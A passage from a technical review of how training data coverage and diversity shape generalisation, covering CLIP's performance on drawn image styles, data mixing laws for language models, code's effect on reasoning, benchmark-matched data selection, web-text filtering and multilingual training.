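Models evidently learn something from photographs that is useful for drawings. In this 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the model trained without renditions scored 17.8%, while guessing would score at most 0.5% because each test offered at least 200 possible answers. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The study's conclusion that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is therefore too strong.

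The experiment also removed sketches, paintings, clipart and every other drawn style at once, so the model lost both the test domain and most of the variety of styles in its training data. A model that had seen paintings and clipart but no sketches might have done much better on sketches.

### Leaving out one style at a time

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* with DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (very simple doodles). Every training set started with about half a million images, mostly photographs, covering all the objects. The researchers then added different combinations of the other styles and adjusted the amounts to keep the sets about the same size, although the set with only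 photographs was slightly smaller. They tested each model on 15 kinds of object, including bananas, lions and tractors, in the chosen test style.

On sketches, a model trained only on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding the other four styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. When the training data also included sketches, among them sketches of the tested objects, accuracy reached 44.3%. The share of the gap that the other styles closed is therefore

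(30.1 − 19.5) / (44.3 − 19.5) = 10.6 / 24.8 ≈ 43%

The same calculation gives very different results for other styles:

| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Test style added as well | Share of gap closed by the other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Quickdraw | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
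| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

For sketches and clipart, broader training data improved performance on a style that the added data did not contain, but by less than half as much as direct examples did.

The share of the gap closed depends on what counts as full performance. A model trained on only photographs and sketches scored 50.3% on sketches, probably because leaving out the other styles makes room for more sketches in a training set of fixed size. If that score counts as full performance, the other styles closed only 34% of the gap.

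The choice of added styles also mattered. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quickdraw made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches helped most with clipart. Examples from neighbouring styles were apparently more useful than variety alone. This is a looser kind of coverage, in which the training data includes styles similar to the test domain but not the domain itself.

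The gains were also smaller when the starting dataset was larger. With a base of about 10 million images, a model trained without any added drawn styles scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding the other styles raised this to only 51.2%. The larger base already contained many sketches and clipart images, so there was less left to gain, and the added images made up a smaller share of the total.

### When some exposure makes things worse

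In these experiments, models that had seen sketches of some objects often did slightly worse on sketches of others than models that had seen no sketches, although one would expect them to do better. With photographs and the other styles in the training data, adding sketches of the 330 objects outside the test changed accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. That drop is only a little larger than the variation between training runs, which was 1.4 points without the sketches and 0.8 with them. For clipart, a similar addition to photographs alone lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.1%.

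Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of 330 objects, a model can learn that a sketch always means one of those objects. At test time, all 345 objects are possible answers, so the model tends to choose one that it has seen as a sketch. To check, the researchers trained the model on sketches of objects outside those 345 instead. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, closing 70% of the original gap.

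This result helps reconcile the two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Removing near-copies left many sketches of other objects in the data, which a model could combine with photographs of the tested objects. Removing all renditions prevented this. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but note that other factors could have contributed.

### Why the doodles failed

The clearest failure is on Quickdraw, a dataset of doodles. A model whose training data included doodles of only some objects recognised new doodles of those objects 50.7% of the time, but doodles of the remaining objects only 1.7% of the time. It had learned to classify doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from photographs.

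The researchers first suspected the captions, half of which named the style, so they trained a model with only neutral captions. This model's final embeddings of doodles lay closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the remaining objects was still 0.7%.

They then examined the layers before the final embedding. For each object in each style, they identified the neurons that contributed most to the answer and the connections between them, then compared these networks across styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.218 for quickdraw doodles and 0.268 for the other styles. The neurons' responses to doodles were also less like their responses to other pictures. In the successful cases, by contrast, the model's most important internal features for clipart and sketches overlapped more with those for other styles after the researchers added other styles to the training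 data.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model generalises to a new style only if it processes that style with enough of the same internal features it uses for familiar ones. On this account, a model that processes doodles separately recognises doodles only of objects it saw drawn that way in training. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes mostly from doodles, the one style where generalisation failed. The lack of detail in doodles might by itself cause both the separate processing and the poor accuracy.

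Experiments with simpler pictures support the idea that variety can change how a network represents images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to identify two properties of an image, such as shape and colour, and withheld some combinations from training. Even with up to four times as many images of the same few combinations, accuracy was 60 to 80 percentage points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Adding more combinations worked much better. When training included more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

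At that point, the network represented a red square roughly as the sum of one list of numbers for "red" and another for "square", so a new combination could be represented by adding the lists for its colour and shape. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representations are exact sums and the lists are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each shape and each colour are enough to handle all the others.

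This is real generalisation, but it appeared only with very dense coverage, far denser than web collections provide. Even in LAION's 400 million images, plausible combinations such as "melted apple" are rare or absent. When the researchers tested CLIP itself, they found the structure only partly present.

The experiments suggest that coverage is the larger cause of CLIP's success with drawings. Direct examples of a style helped more than breadth in every case Kempf and colleagues tested, and in most styles accuracy on the tested objects rose roughly in proportion to the number of examples. But coverage can also come from related images, since sketches of other objects, or the tested objects in neighbouring styles, helped considerably too.

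### How far this applies to language models

For text as for images, a test is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, and removing copies of the test questions is not enough to make it so. The reworded test questions that Spiesberger and colleagues studied act much like domain contamination. Training on questions that had similar embeddings but did not match any test question did not bring the same gain, so sharing a topic with the test may not be enough to produce it.

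Training data seems to matter for language models too. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining data largely determines how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, while the model's design has little influence.

The percentages do not carry over to language models. These were small models that chose from a fixed list of answers, and they had been trained on photographs of every tested object, so only the style was new. A language model trained without any medical text would be worse off than a CLIP model trained without sketches, because it would lack the facts as well as the style. The closer comparison is a language model tested on familiar facts in an unfamiliar format. But a language model can also reason in several steps and learn from examples in its input, which may let it handle new cases that CLIP could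 not.

Domains are also harder to separate in text. A novel may explain how a poison works, and a discussion of code may contain a lesson in statistics. The image results suggest that even small amounts of a domain left in the training data can matter. The random LAION sample contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, along with many ambiguous pictures, and the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the one trained with 13 million.

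## How the mixture of domains shapes a language model

Researchers can also study domains in language models by varying each one's share of the training data without removing any completely. Developers pay for these experiments because they have to choose a data mixture before the main training run, and testing mixtures at full size would cost too much. The resulting formulas, known as data mixing laws, also give some evidence of how much domains help one another and how much they compete.

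### How a data mixing law works

Suppose domain j supplies a share p_j of the training data. No share can be negative, and the shares must add up to one, so giving more room to code always takes room from something else. For a fixed model size and number of tokens, a mixing law predicts the loss on each domain from the shares. Ye and colleagues proposed one of the first in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024):

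L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij p_j)

L_i is the loss on new text from domain i, c_i is the part that no mixture removes, and k_i scales the rest. Each t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, with lower values meaning a larger reduction. Researchers train small models on different mixtures and fit c_i, k_i and t_ij to the results. They then assign each domain a weight w_i according to its importance to them, and search for the domain shares that minimise the weighted sum Σ_i w_i L_i.

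To see what the fitted numbers mean, suppose that, for the loss on mathematical text, t is −2 for mathematics, −1 for code and 0 for web pages. Moving ten percentage points of the data from web pages to code multiplies the reducible loss by exp(−0.1), which cuts it by about 10%. Taking those ten points from mathematics instead raises the reducible loss by about 11%. Under this law, then, whether code is good for mathematics depends on what the code replaces. This matters a great deal in the dispute over code below.

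Other methods choose the mixture without an explicit formula. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, first trains a small reference model on equal shares of every domain. It then trains a second small model, shifting weight towards the domains where that model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The average domain weights over this second run become the mixture for the large model. For RegMix, introduced in 2024, Liu and colleagues trained 512 models of a million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 domains, then used regression to predict the best mixture.

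In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They found that million-parameter models are too small to rank mixtures reliably. Rankings from models of that size had a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking from billion-parameter models, compared with at least 0.89 for models of 15 million parameters or more. The number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of domains. In a test with 64 domains, a billion-parameter model trained on the fitted mixture did about 12% better on downstream tasks than one trained on every domain in proportion to its size.

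*LinMix* (2026) points out that a developer can raise a small domain's share far above its natural level only by repeating its text, and that repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes.

### Why mixing laws hold

Until recently, these laws were supported only by their fit to experimental results. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) derive one from assumptions about what a model has to learn. They treat each domain as a list of skills whose frequencies follow a power law. The common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, are the same in every domain, while each rare skill belongs to only one. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its training loss most.

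Domains then compete for room. Raising code's share makes rare coding skills matter more to the training loss, so the model learns more of them and fewer rare skills from elsewhere. The predicted loss on domain i is

L_i ≈ c_i · x_i^(−b_i) + A_i · (D p_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

where x_i is how far down domain i's list the model gets, and depends on the shares of all the domains. The first term is the loss from skills the model never learned. The second comes from skills it saw too few times to learn well, and depends only on D p_i, the number of tokens from that domain. E_i is irreducible.

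Suppose a model has room for 300 specialised skills and trains on two domains that are alike in every way, with b = 1. With equal shares of the data, it learns 150 skills from each. If the first domain gets 80% of the data and the second 20%, it learns 200 skills from the first and 100 from the second. Compared with the even split, the loss from missing skills falls by 25% on the first domain and rises by 50% on the second, so the even split is better if we care about both equally.

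Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 models with a billion parameters each, every one trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. The formula's average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the best earlier law and 6.99% for Ye and colleagues' law. It used 85 fitted numbers, compared with 595 for the best earlier law.

In this theory, domains compete but hardly any transfer occurs between them, because one domain's specialised skills never help with another's. The theory's good fit suggests that competition and coverage explain most of how loss changes when the domains' shares change. But the fit does not show that domains are separate, because the formula also fitted simulated data well when domains shared up to 40% of their specialised skills. The theory also implies that competition eases as models grow and have room for more skills, so experiments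 on small models may exaggerate how much domains compete.

### Equal shares are hard to beat

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared existing ways of choosing a mixture with the simplest one, which gives every domain an equal share. They trained models of 160 million parameters on six sets of two to seven domains, such as scientific papers, books and code. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, averaged over the domains. Equal shares gave perplexities between 16.5 and 47.2. The table shows how much each method's perplexity differed from that of equal shares, with negative numbers indicating improvements.

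| Method | Sets on which it beat equal shares | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying ten mixtures and keeping the best | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Aioli (the researchers' own method) | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

No existing method beat equal shares on all six datasets. Methods such as DoReMi fell short because the parameter values in their formulas were wrong. The formulas themselves were sound, since Ye and colleagues' law could explain 99% of the variation in loss when fitted to enough runs. Aioli, which keeps re-estimating these values during training, beat equal shares on all six datasets, but it lowered perplexity by less than 1% on average.

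Dai and Zheng's theory offers a reason why equal shares do so well in the *Aioli* experiments. If competition for the model's capacity were the only effect, the best training mixture would match the target's weights exactly. The *Aioli* target weighted all domains equally, so the best mixture should be close to equal shares, with slightly more data from domains that are harder to learn. The larger gain in *Olmix* is compatible with this, because *Olmix* compared its mixture with natural proportions and its target was a set of downstream tasks.

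Counting the *Aioli* result as evidence for diversity would be premature at best, even though equal shares have the highest entropy of any mixture of the same domains. The test covered exactly the domains in the training data, so a model trained evenly on all of them had the best coverage of the test.

### What each domain contributes

Researchers usually derive mixing laws from small models they train for the purpose. Hamidieh and colleagues instead used the 52 models mentioned earlier, which have documented training data and range from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web pages) and measured the models' performance on eleven tests.

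They start from the basic scaling law and let each domain change how quickly additional data helps on a given test:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) · Π_k (p_k D)^(−γ_k p_k)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all domains are multiplied. For a fixed mixture, the total exponent on D is β + Σ_k γ_k p_k, so each domain adjusts the exponent in proportion to its share. A positive γ_k means that data from domain k lowers the loss on this test faster than the baseline rate, and a negative γ_k means that it lowers the loss more slowly. Hamidieh and colleagues call the negative case interference, although the data may do no harm.

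Taking the mixture into account improved the predictions most on programming tests. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, the basic law explained 41% of the variation between models left out of the fit (an R² of 0.41), while the new law explained 92%. On MBPP, another programming test, the figure rose from 20% to 88%. Including the mixture may matter more than the particular formula. When the researchers added model size and total tokens to Ye and colleagues' law, its median R² across the tests was 0.910, compared with 0.906 for the new law, although it did much worse on its worst test.

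Code also changed how quickly models improved with more data. Among models trained on versions of the Dolma collection, the data exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code. At these exponents, ten times more data cuts the reducible loss by about 65% with code and about 34% without it.

These exponents are rough estimates. Model size and amount of data rise together in the 52 models, so the basic law fits almost equally well with values of β that differ by a factor of ten. The ordering is better supported, since models trained with code did better at every size. The result is mostly about coverage, because HumanEval tests code.

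The better evidence for transfer comes from domains that differ from the test. On HumanEval, the adjustment was +1.34 for mathematics, compared with +0.47 for code. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it was +0.88 for code. Books (−0.90) and encyclopedias (−0.69) interfered most clearly on HumanEval. Some estimates are odd, such as the negative adjustment for scientific papers on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions.

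Hamidieh and colleagues also looked for pairs of domains that help more together than separately. Code with science and code with mathematics had the largest positive effects, and mathematics with books had the clearest negative one. Similarity of topic did not explain these effects. On a scale where identical domains score 1, code scored 0.31 with both science and mathematics, while web pages and books scored 0.50 and showed no such effect. However, adding the pairs to the law raised the median R² only from 0.906 to 0.912 and slightly lowered the mean, so the evidence for pair effects is weaker than the evidence for single-domain effects.

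Hamidieh and colleagues warn that all these estimates are only associations and that the models' mixtures vary along only about two independent directions. The shares of books, science and legal text tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. Mathematics never exceeded a few percent of the data, so its large adjustment is estimated from a narrow range. More than half the models solved no HumanEval problems, so the researchers used a loss instead, which measures how well each model predicted a correct answer, in bits per byte (lower is better). Across the models, this loss had a correlation of only −0.54 with the share of problems solved.

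As a check, they trained new models on the mixtures that the law predicted would be best and worst for each test. For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. With 150 million parameters, the two models scored 0.72 and 1.06 bits per byte. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst on all three tests, with both 150 million and 30 million parameters. The law also predicted that a third mixture, which gave all domains equal shares, would score between the two, but it did so in only three of the six comparisons. On IFEval, the equal mixture scored best of the three at 30 million parameters.

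### How the training data links one loss to another

A mixing law predicts loss from the shares of the domains. Another kind of law predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on two datasets, such as web text and exam questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model could reach on each dataset by training on the given data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Plotting L_y against L_x for many checkpoints gives a curve similar to the one image researchers use to calculate effective robustness. Training a model for longer moves it along its curve, and the researchers wanted to know what would move it onto a different one.

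Each experiment varied one factor and measured how the curve relating training loss to downstream performance shifted. Changing the pretraining data, for example from a general web collection to a collection from many sources, shifted the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different internal design, shifted it only slightly. Changing how text is split into tokens also had a minor effect, and changing model size had little or none. Two models that learn from the same data and reach the same training loss should therefore do about equally well on the downstream tests, even if their designs differ.

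This is strong evidence that the data determines how ability is spread across tests, but weaker evidence about diversity, because the collections also differ in quality, style and topic. Removing duplicates from one collection, the Pile, shifted the curve a little even though the list of domains stayed the same.

### Does code improve other abilities?

The best-known claim of transfer between domains is that training on code improves a model's general reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual explanations: code is logically consistent, builds large structures from small parts, and is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

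In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters to test how code in the training data affects other abilities. Their best model trained first on an even mix of code and text, then mostly on text. It scored 8.2% higher, in relative terms, on reasoning in ordinary language than a model trained only on text. When they varied the share of code in a single stage of training, reasoning scores peaked at 25% code, 3.4% above a model trained without code. Scores stayed near that level up to 75% code, but a model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one trained without it. Scores for knowledge of the world fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%.

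The more recent *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the general claim. The researchers built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanations. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another with only the programs removed and replaced by more of the other data. The model trained with the programs was better at programming, as expected, but scored 14.4% lower on mathematics. The difference was larger on hard problems. That model scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench but 0.4% higher on GSM8K's simpler word problems.

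The two studies disagree partly because they define code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup such as HTML and Markdown, which often contains ordinary prose, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this mixed material produced much of the earlier gain. The comparisons also differed. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced general text with code, while Zhao and colleagues replaced code with more mathematics, web pages and books, so scores on hard mathematics may have risen because the model was trained on more mathematics. Their result shows that the replacement data was better than code for learning mathematics, but leaves open whether code itself harms mathematical ability.

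*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) addresses this problem with both kinds of experiment, one in which code replaces ordinary language and one in which code is added to a fixed amount of language. The second is a more direct test of whether training on code helps with other tasks, but it also gives the model more data in total.

The order of training matters too. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model trained on code and then on mathematics solved 15.3% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 13.1% for a model trained only on the mathematics. Mixing the same amounts of code and mathematics in one stage gave 12.1%. Code therefore helped when it came first and hurt slightly when it was mixed in, although both models trained on code also trained for much longer than the mathematics-only model.

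The effect also varies between tests of apparently similar abilities. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code did better on some tests of scientific and social reasoning but worse on tests of physical common sense. Mathematics data also had mixed effects in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It raised scores on CodeForces, which tests competitive programming, by 37%, but lowered scores on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does, by 17%.

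Together, these studies provide evidence that training on code helps models with particular tasks, but it seems unlikely to improve their reasoning in general. Worked explanations that combine code or mathematics with ordinary language probably help reasoning more than programs alone.

### Which domains, and how many

The number of domains depends on how researchers label the text (*Olmix* splits a single web collection into 24), but the small models that Hamidieh and colleagues trained allow a fairer comparison because their mixtures draw on the same seven domains. The predicted best and worst mixtures for HumanEval each gave 50% to one domain, 40% to another and 2% to each of the remaining five. Both have an entropy of 1.10, or 3.0 effective domains, but their losses were 0.72 and 1.06 bits per byte. The mixture with equal shares has 7.0 effective domains and a loss of 0.87, so whether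 evening out the shares helped or hurt depended on which domains had the largest shares before.

The content of a domain can matter as much as its share of the training data. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with more structured examples, which set out their steps explicitly, but kept the total amount of mathematics, the number of domains and their shares the same. Average scores on mathematics rose by 17.6%, with gains on hard problems and small losses on easy ones, while programming scores fell by about 1%.

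The number of domains matters more when the target is broad. A model that must do well on law, medicine and code needs data relevant to all three, and under Dai and Zheng's theory the best training mixture spreads out as the target does. The first small share of a domain also tends to help the most. In their formula, the loss from too little data falls steeply as a domain's share rises from near zero, then flattens out. At zero the formula predicts an infinite loss, so Dai and Zheng had to leave out such cases when fitting it. Mixing laws of this kind are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer removes a domain.

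*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which two kinds of training data were each necessary. The model had to follow a chain of relationships between invented people, such as the employer of someone's neighbour, and name the person at the end. One source of training data stated single relationships, and the other gave worked examples of following a chain. The researchers left some relationships out of the worked examples and tested the model on chains that needed them. Mixtures of the two sources beat either source alone in every reported setting, because the model needed the worked examples to learn how to follow a chain and the statements to learn the missing relationships. Chains of four steps needed a larger share of plain statements than chains of two or three.

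## When narrower data does better

The domains in a broad dataset compete for training time and for room in the network. In Dai and Zheng's theory of data mixing, this competition eases as models grow. Narrow data should therefore do best in small models and short training runs, and broad data should catch up as models grow and training runs lengthen. Experiments with artificial facts, web pages and languages mostly support this, although the results also depend on the tests used.

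### Varied examples take longer to learn

*Facts in Stats*, which placed facts inside templates, shows most clearly how diverse data can lengthen training. It used small four-layer models, 10 templates and 100 facts. Each fact was a pair of tokens, and the model had to produce the second after seeing the first. Diversity was the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training, from 10% to 90%. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often at all diversity levels, so only the number of fact-template combinations changed.

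Models trained with intermediate diversity had the best recall in unfamiliar templates after about 3,000 training steps, but the high-diversity models had caught up by 16,000 steps. Models trained with very low diversity recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates, but more training did not fix their poor recall in unfamiliar ones, except when facts always occupied the same positions in the sequence.

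The researchers also tried to repair a model trained at 10% diversity by retraining only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into predictions, on data with 90% diversity. Recall barely improved. In the reverse experiment, they retrained only the last layer of a high-diversity model on narrow data, and the model generalised perfectly. When they let the whole network continue training on the narrow data, its performance dropped. Narrow training had evidently damaged the features themselves, so retraining the last layer could not fix the first model. It is less clear how much varied data would repair it if the whole network could change.

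In this experiment, the small network had enough capacity to learn a general solution, but learning it took longer with more diverse data. The delay came mainly from the last layer. When the researchers copied that layer from a well-trained model and froze it, recall improved at about the same pace at every level of diversity from 50% to 90%.

### Selecting data to match a test

Developers can also narrow their data by choosing documents that resemble the tasks they care about. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, did this for ten standard benchmarks, using example questions set aside for training, not the test questions. The researchers computed embeddings for these examples and for 10 million web documents, then ranked the documents by their similarity to each example. A document's score was its best rank for any single example, so a page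 very similar to one question scored higher than a page loosely related to many. They trained a simple classifier to predict the scores, applied it to the whole collection, and kept the top 10% of the tokens.

Across more than 500 models, the matched data reached the same average score on the ten benchmarks as the best existing filters with 35% to 55% of the computation. Compared with unfiltered data, it needed only 21%. The researchers also selected data to match 39 other benchmarks, and compared the results in models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

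| Training data | Average score on the ten benchmarks | Average score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Standard quality filter (DCLM-Baseline) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the standard filter, selecting data to match the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. The ten benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, common sense and language understanding, so even a target that looks broad can be narrow enough to weaken a model's other abilities.

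Matching a single benchmark had a much larger effect. In shorter training runs, a model trained on data matched to PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored 82.6% on PIQA but only 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained on data matched to MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 74.1% on PIQA. Across all ten benchmarks, a model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0%, and five of the ten single-target models averaged less than that. A model trained on data matched to all ten benchmarks at once averaged 62.3%.

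The Apple researchers then broadened the target by matching the data to increasing numbers of the 39 benchmarks, and tested the models on the original ten. Scores stayed flat from one target benchmark to five, then rose steadily with more. The researchers always kept 10% of the tokens, so the gain did not come from a larger dataset, but it may still come from better coverage of the ten tests.

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that data aligned with benchmarks also limits how broadly a network's internal representations develop. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model four times, on about 1.2 trillion tokens each time. The first run used varied data throughout. The second used the same data but kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, high for the whole run. For the first half of the third run, they used a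 random tenth of the usual examples, each repeated ten times. For the first half of the fourth, another language model rewrote the text in simpler words and translated all the code into JavaScript. The third and fourth runs both switched to the varied data for the second half.

Zou and colleagues then estimated an exponent for each weight matrix that describes how quickly the large values in its spectrum thin out. Researchers often associate exponents between 2 and 6 with well-trained networks. The table gives the share of matrices in that range at the end of training.

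| Training run | Matrices with an exponent between 2 and 6 |
|---|---|
| Varied data | 78.6% |
| Varied data, high learning rate throughout | 61.2% |
| Repeated examples in the first half | 81.3% |
| Simplified examples in the first half | 77.2% |

These numbers only weakly support the claim. Changing the learning rate moved the statistic by 17 points, while narrowing the data moved it by less than 3, and repetition moved it in the direction that is supposed to be good. Zou and colleagues emphasize differences between individual layers, where the simplified data had a clearer effect. But they report no task scores for any of the four models, so they don't show whether these changes in the weights affected what the models could do. None of the four runs used data chosen to resemble a benchmark.

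Another of their experiments gives a reason to distrust the statistic. When they removed repeated prompts from a collection of image and text data, the share of matrices in the preferred range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, but scores rose in four of five groups of tests. Optimizing a model for benchmarks could plausibly narrow its capabilities, but Apple's test scores are much better evidence for this than the statistic is.

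### Filtered and unfiltered web text

Most developers discard the majority of the web text they collect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether this would still make sense if computing power were no constraint. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter removed documents with fewer than two common English words such as "the" and "of", and kept about half the tokens. Another kept the 28% that a classifier recognised as English. The strictest removed duplicates and text that a classifier rated as low quality, and kept only 2.1%. The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times, to find the lowest loss achievable with each.

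In a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample did worse than four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample did better than all five if training went on long enough.

The unfiltered sample had more variety than the filtered versions, but it also had more text, so models repeated it less during training. The strictest version held only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues replaced it with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text. Models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better, but that sample was nearly seven times larger than the replacement, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of variety from that of more distinct text.

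To see how bad the additional text could be and still help, Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order. This hurt the smallest model. But at 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained with the scrambled documents did better than models trained without them, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together, which a large enough model can use. Strings of random letters did not consistently help, but they did less harm to larger models.

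They illustrate the role of capacity with a simple linear model. Suppose that several tasks have entirely separate inputs, and that the model has rank r, which means that it can carry at most r independent patterns from input to output. The smallest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

excess error = σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

Here ρ is the number of patterns that the tasks require together, and σ_j is the strength of the j-th pattern, starting with the strongest. If the tasks' outputs are also separate, each task needs one pattern. A model of rank 3 learns all of three useful tasks with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If the data also contains a useless task with a strength of 2.5, the same model drops the weakest useful task, and its excess error is 1² = 1. A model of rank 4 learns all four tasks, so the useless one does no harm. Real language models are not linear, but the example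 shows how the same useless data can harm a small model but not a large one.

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on English web pages, educational pages and artificially generated articles. Common Crawl already contains pages like the first two, so the results show more about how well models learn familiar material than about how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. Scores on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier. The study is therefore good evidence that large models can tolerate broad, messy data, but only indirect evidence that such data makes them more general.

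### Does adding languages hurt?

The larger models trained on the unfiltered sample predicted English text better than those trained on the English-only version, although more than 70% of the unfiltered sample had failed the English filter. This is surprising because many earlier studies found that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each of them, an effect called the curse of multilinguality.

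The curse still appears in recent experiments. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models that convert informal spelling into standard spelling. On average, a language did best when the model covered two or three languages. With twelve languages, performance was about 40% below its peak, and 52% below when the researchers capped total training data. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images. Although the researchers held the data and computation for each language constant, scores on the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks as they added more languages. A larger model recovered the losses and had the best score on every benchmark.

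Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found the same dependence on size in a study of 774 training runs. The loss penalty from additional languages shrank as models grew. They also adapted the basic scaling law to allow for transfer, replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number. Leaving out a correction for repeated text, it is

D_eff = D_t + Σ τ_i D_i + τ_other D_other

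D_t is the number of tokens in the language being tested, D_i the number in another language i, and D_other the number in all the remaining languages. The weight τ_i is how much a token in language i helps relative to one in the tested language. If τ were 0.2 for French when testing Spanish, five French tokens would help as much as one Spanish token. Giving the main other languages separate weights raised the share of variation explained on new mixtures from 66% to 82%.

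Longpre and colleagues also compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on a single language. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need twice as many tokens to match the single-language model in the first language. On average it needed more, so interference outweighed transfer. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, though, and interference was weaker between languages with the same script.

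*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result for 3-billion-parameter models. Each model trained on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens divided among 25 to 400 other languages. When each language's share matched its frequency in the source collection, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got larger shares, English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

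The first of these comparisons is a fairly weak test of diversity, because the languages beyond the most common 25 are so rare in the collection that adding them in natural proportions hardly changes the effective number of languages. The rise when languages have more even shares may reflect greater diversity, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute it partly to the poor quality of the available text in rare languages.

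DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, extends the argument about quality in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). Its researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and one other language. Better English data improved scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average, and better data in the other languages improved English scores by 1.2%. The researchers conclude that much of the curse of multilinguality comes from poor data rather than limited model capacity. The experiments show that data quality affects transfer between languages, but each model learned only two languages, so they don't test what happens as the number of languages grows.

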